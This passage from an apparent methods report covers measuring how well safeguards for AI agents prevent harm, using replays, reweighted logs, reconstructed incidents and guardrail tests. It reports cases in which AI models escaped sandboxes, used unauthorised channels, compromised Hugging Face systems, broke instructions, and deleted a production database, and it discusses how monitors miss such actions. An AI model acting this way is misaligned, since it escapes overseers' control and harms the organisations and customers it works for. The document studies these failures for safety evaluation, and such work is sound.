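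To estimate an average over many sessions, one old-model control for each new-model branch is enough, and any remaining budget should go to more sessions. Suppose harm occurs in 10% of the old model's branches and 5% of the new model's, starting from points that testers chose as risky. With one branch per model at each of 200 points, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5 percentage points. With 800 points, it is about ±2.6 percentage points.

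A claim about one session needs many branches from the same point. If three branches all end harmlessly, the true rate of harm from that point could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Thirty harmless branches lower that bound to about 10%.

Testers sometimes try to remove the noise by setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks its most likely next word. In Gonuguntla's controls, half of the large model's branches and more than 90% of the small model's still departed from the recording. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how the servers compressed and ran each model. But the two models were compressed differently, so the study's results don't separate the server's effect from the model's.

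The company can measure this noise by running two control branches from each point with its live-service settings. Differences between the controls come from the model and the servers. If the controls resemble each other but differ from the recording, the likely cause is a faulty reconstruction or a change to the service since the recording.

Branching at every step quickly becomes impractical. A 50-step session with three possible changes at each step and ten repeats needs 1,500 reruns. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a program to predict which events in a run would matter most if removed. On unfamiliar kinds of run, its top five picks covered 93% of the events that full replay ranked highest, compared with 45% for random picks. Random picks could reach 45% only if the candidate lists were short, so long coding sessions,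 with more candidates, may be harder.

Such a ranking helps engineers find decisive moments. To estimate a rate, the company could use the ranking only to set the selection probabilities for a weighted sample.

### Estimating the outcome from logs alone

Off-policy evaluation is a statistical alternative to rebuilding environments. It reweights old runs so that they represent what a new policy would have done. For each recorded action, the analyst divides the new model's probability of taking it by the old model's, and then multiplies these ratios over the run:

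$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad W = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen before step $t$. The average of $W_i\,y_i$ over the logged sessions estimates the new model's rate of harm, where $y_i$ is 1 if session $i$ was harmful and 0 otherwise. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both models. This is the importance sampling that investigators use for rare answers, applied to a whole run. It requires that the old model had some chance of doing everything the new one might do.

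The weights become very uneven as runs get longer. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted runs would contain as much information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

Suppose the invented agent chooses between a cautious and a quick action at every step. The old model picks the cautious one 80% of the time and the new model 60%. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 0.75 for a cautious action and 2 for a quick one, so the average squared ratio is $0.8 \times 0.75^2 + 0.2 \times 2^2 = 1.25$. The average weight stays at 1, but each extra step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.25. The expected effective sample size is roughly the number of sessions divided by the average squared weight.

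| Steps per session | Average squared weight | Effective sessions out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 21,000 |
| 20 | 87 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 3 |

With 50 steps, the effective sample size computed from the logged weights would often be above 100. That is too high, because the sessions with the largest weights are so rare that the log probably contains none of them.

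The same collapse occurs with real data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares treatment policies using records of 500 patients. For an ordinary language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient accounted for 63% of the total weight. Even a policy fitted to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of about 2.5.

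Free text makes the problem worse, since an agent can write the same deletion in many ways and the old model may have given the new model's wording almost no probability. Even a single reply is a long series of word choices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tried this kind of weighting on 4,961 logged answers. The effective sample size was 0.6% of the total for a model with a changed system prompt. It should have been 100% for an exact copy of the original model but was 26%, so the calculated probabilities were themselves unreliable.

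Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, about as well as guessing. The logs contained too few answers like those the new models would typically give, and adjusting the weights cannot add more.

Leaving out the ratios for steps after the harmful event can improve the estimate, since later actions cannot have caused the harm. This method dates from *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000). It helps if harm usually comes early, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it does not always reduce the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the method doubles the variance. The paper also gives conditions under which the variance for long runs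 grows with the square of the length instead of exponentially.

A doubly robust estimate adds a prediction of the outcome. For a single step, with $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ as the predicted outcome of the logged action and $\hat{V}(s)$ as the average prediction over the new model's actions, it is

$$\hat{V}(s) + \rho\left(y - \hat{Q}(s,a)\right).$$

The weight now multiplies only the prediction's error, so good predictions reduce the noise. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends this to many steps by applying the formula at each step in turn, with the estimate for the remaining steps included in the outcome. It also shows that the variance can remain large even with perfect predictions if the environment responds randomly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, doubly robust estimates ranked pairs of models correctly 94.1% of the time, against 94.4%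 for generating new answers and scoring them, so using the old logs did not improve the rankings.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods on agents that shop, answer questions and carry out tasks in simulated homes and laboratories. The weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation with the agents' true performance, where 1 is a perfect ranking, averaged −0.61 for plain weighting and −0.15 for doubly robust estimates. The paper's alternative, a simulator of the environment trained on the logs, averaged 0.82. Most of those correlations rest on five versions of one agent that differ only in how often it acts at random. Even a correct ranking does not show how often an agent causes harm, and a simulator trained on old logs has little data to draw on when an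 agent does something new.

Weighting can still work for short runs with few possible actions and known probabilities, such as runs in which a safeguard asks for permission at random. For free-form coding sessions, the company should run the new model. Branched replays would also give it true outcomes for checking estimates that take less compute, as Gonuguntla suggests.

### Users, attackers and operators who adapt

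Even a perfect reconstruction leaves out how people respond to the new system. If the new agent refuses a request, the user may reword it, but the old logs contain only the rewordings that followed the old agent's refusals. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how different wording can lead the agent to a different plan, which changes how the environment responds and so the outcome.

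Suppose a log replay shows that a safeguard would block 80 of 100 harmful requests. If the users behind half of the blocked requests reword them, and half of the reworded requests get through, 20 more requests succeed and the safeguard's efficacy is 60% instead of 80%.

Attackers try repeatedly and learn from each failure. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of being blocked, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns would do better, while one who repeats a request that the safeguard always blocks would never succeed. Testers can find out which case is closer to reality only by having skilled people attack the new system and adapt to its responses.

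Operators may change more slowly, by granting a reliable agent more access. In the earlier illustration, the agent had access to the whole disk in 4% of sessions and did harm in 1 in 2,000 of them. It did harm in 1 in 100,000 of the other sessions, for a total of about 30 harmful events per million sessions. Suppose a new agent halves both rates, and operators trust it enough to give it whole-disk access in 12% of sessions. The total rises to about 34 per million, even though the new agent is safer at each level of access.

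Replays can estimate the two halved rates, but not the 12% share of sessions with whole-disk access. Before release, the company could calculate the incidence for several plausible shares. On these figures, the new agent does more total harm than the old one if more than about 10% of sessions have whole-disk access, so the company could cap access below that level until it has seen how customers use the agent.

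## Using reconstructed past incidents

Harm is rare, so a replay of ordinary sessions will contain few harmful events or none. The invented company can replay more of them by reconstructing the 12 incidents it already knows about. By running the new configuration on these reconstructions, the company can estimate the chance that it would have avoided an incident, given that the incident occurred under the old configuration and that somebody recorded it.

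### Why this is neither an incidence nor an efficacy

Let $b$ be the old configuration and $a$ the new one, and let $R_s = 1$ if someone detected and recorded a harmful event in session $s$. A reconstruction estimates

$$v = \Pr\left[Y_s(a) = 0 \mid Y_s(b) = 1,\ R_s = 1\right].$$

The efficacy of $a$ compared with $b$ covers all sessions, including those that ended well under $b$. It splits into two parts:

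$$\text{Eff}(a,b) = \underbrace{\Pr[Y_s(a)=0 \mid Y_s(b)=1]}_{\text{old harm prevented}} - \underbrace{\frac{\Pr[Y_s(a)=1,\ Y_s(b)=0]}{\Pr[Y_s(b)=1]}}_{\text{new harm caused}}$$

A reconstruction can estimate the first part, but only for recorded events. It cannot estimate the second part, because new harm occurs in sessions that previously ended well.

A new model can avoid most past incidents and still cause more harm than the old one. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions, a backup folder has almost the same name as the folder to delete. The old model deletes the wrong folder in 12 sessions, and its caution prevents the mistake in the other 988. When the company reconstructs the 12 incidents, the new model avoids 11. But if the new model would delete the wrong folder in 30 of the other 988 sessions, it would do harm in 31 sessions instead of 12. The reconstructions would miss those 30 errors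 because the register of incidents lists only the cases where the old model's caution failed.

The register also does not record how many sessions contained a similar danger, so it has no denominator for calculating a rate. A systematic search can supply one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. If the review found every case, the rate in these tests was about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2. This does not measure the rate in customers' use.

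Finally, people report some kinds of harm more readily than others. A customer whose program stops working will complain within the hour, while one who has lost some old photographs may not notice for a year. If the safeguard mainly stops deletions that break programs, the reported incidents will make it look more effective than it is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for running online services, lists the same bias among the threats to research that uses records of real outages.

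### A safeguard that stops 11 of 12 incidents

Suppose the invented company's safeguard stops 11 of the 12 incidents, or 92%. The exact 95% interval is about 62% to 99.8%. That interval treats the 12 as a random sample of incidents that customers might report, and it does not cover other harmful events. If a share $w$ of all harmful events are like the recorded ones, and the safeguard's efficacy for the rest is $e$, then its overall efficacy is

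$$0.917\,w + e\,(1-w).$$

The company has no evidence about $e$. If the safeguard never causes harm itself, $e$ lies between 0 and 1, which gives these ranges:

| Share of harmful events like the recorded ones | Lowest overall efficacy | Highest overall efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 93% |
| 50% | 46% | 96% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |

If the incidents resemble half of all harmful events, overall efficacy could be anywhere from 46% to 96%, even if the 92% figure is exactly right. Using the ends of the interval around that figure widens the range to 31–99.9%.

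The share could be much lower than half. The company estimated from its labelled sample that 139 of 200,000 logged sessions were harmful. If all 12 incidents came from those logs, customers reported only about 9% of the harmful sessions. The company would have to check whether the unreported sessions resemble the reported ones.

It can do this by reconstructing the harmful sessions that reviewers found in the logs, since it knows each session's chance of selection. In its first sample, reviewers found 40 flagged harmful sessions and one unflagged harmful session that represented 99. If the safeguard stops all 40 flagged sessions, the estimated share of harm prevented is 100% if it also stops the unflagged one and 29% if it doesn't. The better sample, which included unflagged sessions only if they contained a write or delete command, should yield about ten unflagged harmful sessions. Each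 would change the estimate by about 7 percentage points instead of 71.

### How to run an incident study

A company that wants to use its incidents as evidence should decide most of the method before it tries the new system on any of them:

1. Write a rule for which events count as incidents and which ones the study will include.
2. Register every event that meets the rule, and record a reason for each one that nobody can rebuild.
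3. Hold back some incidents from everyone who develops the model or the safeguard.
4. Match each incident with sessions that ended without harm but had the same level of access and a similar task.
5. Run every incident and every matched session several times, with and without the change.
6. Have reviewers judge the final state without knowing which configuration produced it or how the original session ended.

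Incident reports need checking because they are often wrong. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, found two that conflicted with their sources, and could not confirm seven. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

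Excluding incidents can also bias the result. Wang and colleagues used AI models to build and review their reconstructions. In a test of the review stage, the reviewers and automatic checks rejected all eight faulty reconstructions but also 11 of 18 sound ones. If the incidents that are hardest to reconstruct are also the hardest to prevent, excluding them makes a safeguard look more effective than it is.

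The study covers 96 incidents in 108 reconstructions, each with a control that lacks only the hazard blamed in the incident report. In one incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the reconstruction, a project's tests use the production database, and in the control they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the data in about half the reconstruction runs and in none of the 15 control runs, which supports the reported explanation. Across all reconstructions, five models did harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

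Because harm recurs in only some runs, the company needs to run each incident several times without the safeguard, as with the control branches in a branched replay. If harm recurs in 25% of runs, ten runs have a 94% chance of reproducing it at least once. The company can then estimate efficacy by comparing the rates of harm with and without the safeguard. If harm recurs in 40% of runs without the safeguard and 4% with it, the safeguard prevents 90% of the harm, not the 96% calculated from the second rate alone. Running 12 incidents ten times each gives 120 results, but the uncertainty interval still has to reflect that there are only 12 incidents.

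Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five mistakes that AI agents had made in his personal file repository, with and without the fix he had added for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the mistake did not happen even without the fix. If he had replayed them only with the fixes, all four fixes would have seemed to work. The fourth mistake, forgetting to update a count in the documentation, returned without its fix, an automatic check, and the check stopped it every time. He ran each condition only three times, so a mistake that never appeared could still be fairly common.

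Wang and colleagues' controls test what caused the harm. The matched sessions in step 4, which are similar sessions that ended well, reveal the safeguard's false alarms. They are needed because a safeguard that blocked every action would stop all 12 incidents. They can also reveal new harm, but only if it is common. After 1,000 harmless runs, the rate of new harm could still be as high as 300 per 100,000 at the 95% confidence level, more than four times the company's old rate of 70. Ruling out new harm above a tenth of the old rate would take about 43,000 harmless runs.

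Hindsight can also inflate a result. Wang and colleagues tested a warning, placed after each tool output, that named the hazard and its consequence. It lowered the rate of harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the rate at 83% to 98%, which shows that the content of the warning mattered and not merely the interruption. But whoever writes such a warning must already know the hazard, so the 2% estimates the harm that would remain if someone had spotted the danger in advance.

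Changing the details of an incident is a partial remedy. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, builds three "sibling" tasks for each newly observed kind of failure, in which the same error could occur but the details specific to the original task are different. It counts a sibling as a recurrence if the error appears in any attempt, so the result depends on the number of attempts. An error with a 20% chance per attempt will appear at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. Counting this way is fine for checking whether an explanation of the failure is right, but a company that wants a rate should average over the attempts.

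### Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes

The most developed study of this kind comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed past fatal crashes in simulation and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. Live evidence about fatal crashes would have taken far too long to collect. Published estimates put the driving needed to show that an automated system prevents them at over 10 billion miles, and Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019.

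They began with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's service operates. They could get suitable records for 92, and they dropped one of those because the road had since changed too much. In the remaining 91 crashes, they considered only the first two parties to collide, a total of 166. They excluded 56 that a Waymo car could not replace, such as motorcyclists and pedestrians, and another 19 because Waymo's map did not fit the crash or the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour. This left 91 drivers to replace, in 72 crashes.

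Because Waymo started from a complete list, readers can see how each exclusion affects the claim. Leaving out crashes on faster roads narrows the target population to the conditions in which the service operates. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also explains this choice to the public. The 15 crashes without records are missing data and may differ from the rest.

Each driver was either the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, or the responder, who had to react to it. Replacing the initiator with Waymo's software tests whether the software would have started the crash, while replacing the responder tests whether it could have avoided a crash that someone else started.

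An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo car that started from the same place at the legal limit would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. Waymo's team therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and began early enough for the Waymo car to be driving normally before the other vehicle came within range of its sensors.

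The invented company faces the same problem. A new agent might open files in a different order and never come across the misleading folder, which could be luck or better judgement. The company can run each incident from the customer's opening request, to test whether the agent gets into the dangerous situation, and again from just before the harmful step, to test whether it gets out. It should report the two results separately, because the second is weak evidence of how often the agent will get into that situation.

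Waymo's simulation assumed that the other driver would not react, even if the real driver had braked. This usually makes Waymo's results look worse, since drivers often do something to avoid a crash. The team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, but whether a crash was avoided never varied between runs.

| Role and type of crash | Simulated | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
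|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, all types | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, at a junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Responder, pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the reconstructed crashes, Waymo's software avoided every crash as the initiator and 82% of the 39 crashes as the responder. Treating those 39 as a sample of the responder crashes that could occur gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 92%. Pooling the two roles would give an avoidance rate of 92%, but that rate depends on how many crashes are in each role and counts 19 crashes twice.

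The perfect score for initiators is less informative than it looks, because a car that always stops at red lights will avoid every crash caused by running one. The score does not measure how often the software would start a crash of a kind that human drivers rarely cause, and Scanlon and colleagues say they cannot determine this from their data. They also warn that human drivers may misread an automated car or behave differently around it, which could produce new crashes in the responder role too.

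Other assumptions could make the Waymo system look better or worse than it is. Police records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so most simulations left it out, although another car might have blocked the sensors' view or the escape route. The simulations also assumed typical sensor performance, not the worst case. But some drivers may have turned into the responder's path only because the responder was speeding, and those crashes might never have begun if a Waymo car had been in the responder's place. Scanlon and colleagues conclude that the results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety impact, and that judging the system by these crashes alone would risk fitting its design to them.

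The comparison is also unfair to human drivers, because the records contain only crashes that they failed to avoid. A careful driver put into the same situations might have avoided many. Waymo's follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, addresses this by running a model of human driving, called NIEON, through the responder crashes, leaving out those in which the car was struck from behind. The model copies Waymo's driving up to the moment of danger, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. The invented company could do the equivalent by running the old agent again on each incident. Waymo has since published crash rates from live driving, which are more direct evidence of its overall safety.

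### OpenAI's tests built from incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described failures by an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured such behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added a monitor that can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing before restoring limited access.

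OpenAI states that improving on these incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is plausible, and would be valuable if true, because developers could then use such tests to predict live behaviour. But OpenAI did not publish test scores, failure rates in production or the number of incidents. It also made several changes at about the same time, so even a documented fall in harm would not show how much of the fall came from improving on the tests. To support the claim, OpenAI could publish the test scores and live failure rates for several versions of the model, along with the amount of use each rate is based on.

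OpenAI gave slightly more detail about the monitor. It replayed a "small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It acknowledged that the model would not always repeat the same action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Without knowing how often the misbehaviour recurred, readers can't work out what share of it the safeguards prevented.

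The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI does not explain whether it rated this case on what happened or on what the command could have done, which would give a higher rating.

OpenAI also reports that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Unlike the replay, this is evidence from live use, but its strength depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI does not give. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by its setting and place replays of past incidents below controlled comparisons in live operation. They argue that a claim should cover only the setting in which it was tested. By that standard, OpenAI's account supports the claim that the safeguards caught more of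 the misbehaviour in these replays, but not yet the claim that they do so in production.

### Repairing known failures

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected to the repair. He thinks the underlying fault is that the model pursues its task even when this means breaking its instructions. In his view, catching more of its attempts does not remove that fault, and a more capable model will find unexpected ways around the monitor. He also points out that OpenAI learned of these escapes largely because the model was trying to deliver results to people, so OpenAI might not know if the model also escaped for other reasons.

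The day after OpenAI's account appeared, the company disclosed a serious new failure, in which its models had broken out of another set of tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models used unauthorised channels to communicate and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that OpenAI had built its tests from an incomplete list of failures. It does not show that the July repairs had failed, because the models were running with reduced safeguards.

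OpenAI replies to this kind of objection that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release a model to a few users first, watch it closely, and be ready to pause. Each new failure then becomes a test. Mowshowitz accepts this approach if developers use it to find and fix the underlying problem, but not if they patch one symptom after another. They therefore disagree partly about whether a given repair fixes the common cause of several failures. OpenAI may have made such a repair. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. If forgetting had caused many different failures, this training could prevent some that nobody had recorded, but Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main cause.

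Stale documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 agent failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged. He patched the problem with automatic checks, each targeting one form of it, and a different form appeared within one to nine days. He attributes these failures to ongoing changes to the repository, so the pattern may not hold for failures that come from a model's own behaviour.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has since stated that, based on retrospective testing, the company believes the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may be right, but it concerns a single event. Even stopping one randomly chosen incident would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a safeguard that stops only 2.5% of such incidents. The claim also doesn't address how often models will run without those safeguards, as they did in July.

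### Whether rules learned from incidents prevent similar ones

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a system that automatically turns incidents into rules. After each step an agent takes, the system checks whether harm has occurred. If it has, the agent tries to contain and undo the damage, then writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to it. In later tasks, the system compares each new plan with the rules and blocks the plan if it matches one. For example, after an agent copied a password file into an ordinary folder, the system added a rule against copying files from system directories into users' folders.

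In the main results, over 90% of incidents led to a rule that prevented the same incident in future runs. Xiao and colleagues ran a separate experiment on whether the rules protect against related incidents. They sampled 100 tasks for a coding agent, 100 for an agent in a simulated home, and 50 for a web-browsing agent, and ran them in three rounds. The first round had no rules, the second used rules generated from the first, and the third used rules revised after the second.

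| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough for a set of tasks that had produced 54 coding incidents, which is encouraging because at least some rules must cover several tasks each. But the rounds reused the same tasks, so the system was credited with preventing incidents it had already encountered. The tasks within each coding category were also very similar, and people had used the datasets' own lists of risks to write the checks that detect harm. Xiao and colleagues interpret the falling counts as evidence that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks. The results support this for close variants of a known failure, but they do not show that the rules would stop a new kind of failure.

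Their harmless tasks are a good model for matched controls. One risky task asks the simulated home agent to put a fork in a microwave, and its harmless counterpart asks it to put in a potato instead. The system reported no false incidents in 50 such harmless tasks. But this tested only the checks that look for harm after each step. A learned rule that blocks plans in advance could still block harmless ones.

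Developers could test generalisation directly by learning the rules from some incidents and trying them on others. They could hold back individual tasks to see whether a rule covers close variants, or whole categories to see whether it helps with unfamiliar failures. They also have to disclose which tests influenced training. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests the company had built after training, and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident.

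The invented company could hold back its four most recent incidents for testing and let its engineers study the other eight. Splitting by date is better than splitting at random, because the company wants to know how the safeguard will handle incidents that have not happened yet. Incidents with the same cause should stay on the same side of the split. If the safeguard stops all four, the 95% interval for the share of such incidents it would stop runs from 40% to 100%. Once the engineers have studied those four to improve the safeguard, the company will need new incidents for the next test.

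## Predicting what a safeguard will prevent in live use

A hypothetical company's safeguard flags 90% of the harmful actions in a static test. Its managers want to know what share of harmful sessions the safeguard will prevent after release. That share could be far below 90%, because flagging an action is only part of preventing harm.

### From a flag to a prevented harm

Suppose a session would end in harm with the safeguard off. To prevent that harm, the safeguard must check the dangerous action and flag it before it takes effect. The flag must then block the action automatically or lead a person to block it. Finally, the agent must not cause the same harm another way, such as by deleting files with a script after the safeguard blocks the delete command.

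Let $H$ stand for such a session, $V$ for the safeguard seeing the action, $F$ for a flag in time, $B$ for a block, and $N$ for no return of the harm. The share of old harm that the safeguard prevents is

$$\Pr[V \mid H]\;\Pr[F \mid V,H]\;\Pr[B \mid F,V,H]\;\Pr[N \mid B,F,V,H].$$

Efficacy is this product minus any new harm that the safeguard causes, measured as a share of the old harm. The company might have these values:

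| Link | Invented value | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the action | 95% | A check of which tools and commands reach the safeguard |
| Flags it in time | 90% | A static test, if it scores actions before they run |
| Flag leads to a block | 85% | An exercise with real reviewers and a normal workload |
| Harm does not return | 80% | Branched replay, with the agent free to continue |

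The product is 58%. In a month with 700 harmful sessions, about 293 would remain, but a company that mistook the 90% detection score for efficacy would expect 70.

The success rate for each step must be measured on cases that passed the earlier steps. Suppose a safeguard flags actions for reviewers to check, and half of all harmful actions are blatant. The safeguard and the reviewers would each catch every blatant action but only a fifth of the subtle ones. Each would therefore catch 60% of a representative set of harmful actions, and multiplying those two rates gives 36%. Together they actually catch 52%, because most of the harmful actions that reach the reviewers are blatant.

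*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) measured both detection and prevention. It tested language models as guardrails that review each of a computer-using agent's actions before they run. The best guardrail, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of 324 actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Its published scores imply that it recognised about 70% of the unsafe actions.

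They then added this guardrail to an agent working on 45 tasks. The requests were harmless, but each task contained a hazard. In one, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history in a browser that also held other history worth keeping. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without the guardrail and 15 with it. The guardrail also halted one task that the agent had completed safely without it.

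The safeguard prevented 2 of 17 unsafe completions, an efficacy of 12%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 36%. Even the top of that range is far below the detection score. The counts are consistent with one run per task in each condition, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

### How many alarms are real

When harm is rare, a safeguard's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones, just as a grader's can. If $\theta$, $c$ and $f$ again stand for the rate of harm, the recall and the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

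$$\frac{c\,\theta}{c\,\theta + f(1-\theta)}.$$

Suppose the company's safeguard has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a reviewer needs ten minutes per alarm. The table shows a month with a million sessions at two rates of harm.

| | 70 harmful per 100,000 | 1 harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 700 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 630 | 9 |
| False alarms | 4,997 | 5,000 |
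| Share of alarms that are real | 11% | 0.2% |
| Reviewers' hours | 938 | 835 |
| Hours per harmful session found | 1.5 | 93 |

The company needs five or six full-time reviewers in either case, because almost all the work comes from harmless sessions. At the lower rate, they read more than 550 alarms for each real one, and people who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms without much thought.

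If the company hires only two reviewers, they can read about a third of the alarms at the higher rate of harm. If flagged actions go through when nobody reads the alarm, even perfect reviewers would make the correct decision in at most 31% of harmful sessions. Blocking every flagged action automatically would wrongly interrupt 5,000 sessions a month. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.063% at the higher rate of harm and to 0.0009% at the lower one.

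This problem can be hard to see in tests because harm is usually much more common in them than in live use. MSD Manuals' *Interpretation of a Hypothetical Leukocyte Esterase (LE) Test Result* gives an example of 1,000 women, 30% of whom have a urinary tract infection. The test detects 71% of infections and is wrongly positive in 15% of the other women, so 67% of positive results are correct. If the error rates were the same but only 70 in 100,000 women had an infection, 0.3% of positive results would be correct.

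In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test set, 40% of the actions are unsafe. The best guardrail was right about 84% of the actions it flagged as unsafe, and its published scores imply that it also flagged about 9% of the safe actions. If only one in 1,000 live actions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of the actions it flagged would be unsafe.

The safeguard might do better in live use, since ordinary actions are easier to judge than those in the test. It correctly allowed all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6%, which would still produce far too many false alarms.

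### Recall on blatant cases

The 90% recall may be an overestimate. Test writers tend to choose obvious examples of harm, and a safeguard that catches those may miss harm that looks like ordinary work. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), which examined a dipstick test for urinary infections in 366 patients, defines it as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between patients whose disease presents differently.

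The bias often comes from how researchers choose their subjects. According to the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, researchers who select people with and without a disease separately tend to include clearer cases than doctors usually see. A test set of flagrant deletions and perfectly routine sessions has the same bias.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated the size of such biases in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, using 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy people as in studies that did not.

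If the company's test exaggerated accuracy by that factor, and all of the error were in recall, its true recall would be about 65% instead of 90%. The estimate of that factor is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 37.3, which corresponds to a true recall from 94% down to 19%. The evidence is firmer for a smaller bias in studies that did not take patients consecutively as they arrived. Their ratio was 1.5 times as high, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.1, and a correction of that size would lower the recall to 86%.

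The bias does not always appear. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, found a sensitivity of 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four whose controls had other diseases. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result is a good reason not to apply a standard correction. The company should instead measure recall on harmful sessions from its own random sample.

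The OSGuard results fit the usual pattern. The Gemini guardrail labelled 83.8% of actions correctly when a model had been told to propose something unsafe, but only 50.0% when the actions came from runs with an added hazard. These figures also count mistakes on harmless actions, so they are not the share of unsafe actions the guardrail caught. Gemini 3 Pro Preview both wrote the unsafe proposals and served as the guardrail, which may have made those proposals easier to recognise.

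### Checking only what the safeguard flags

Verification bias occurs when the result of a test affects which cases anyone checks. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
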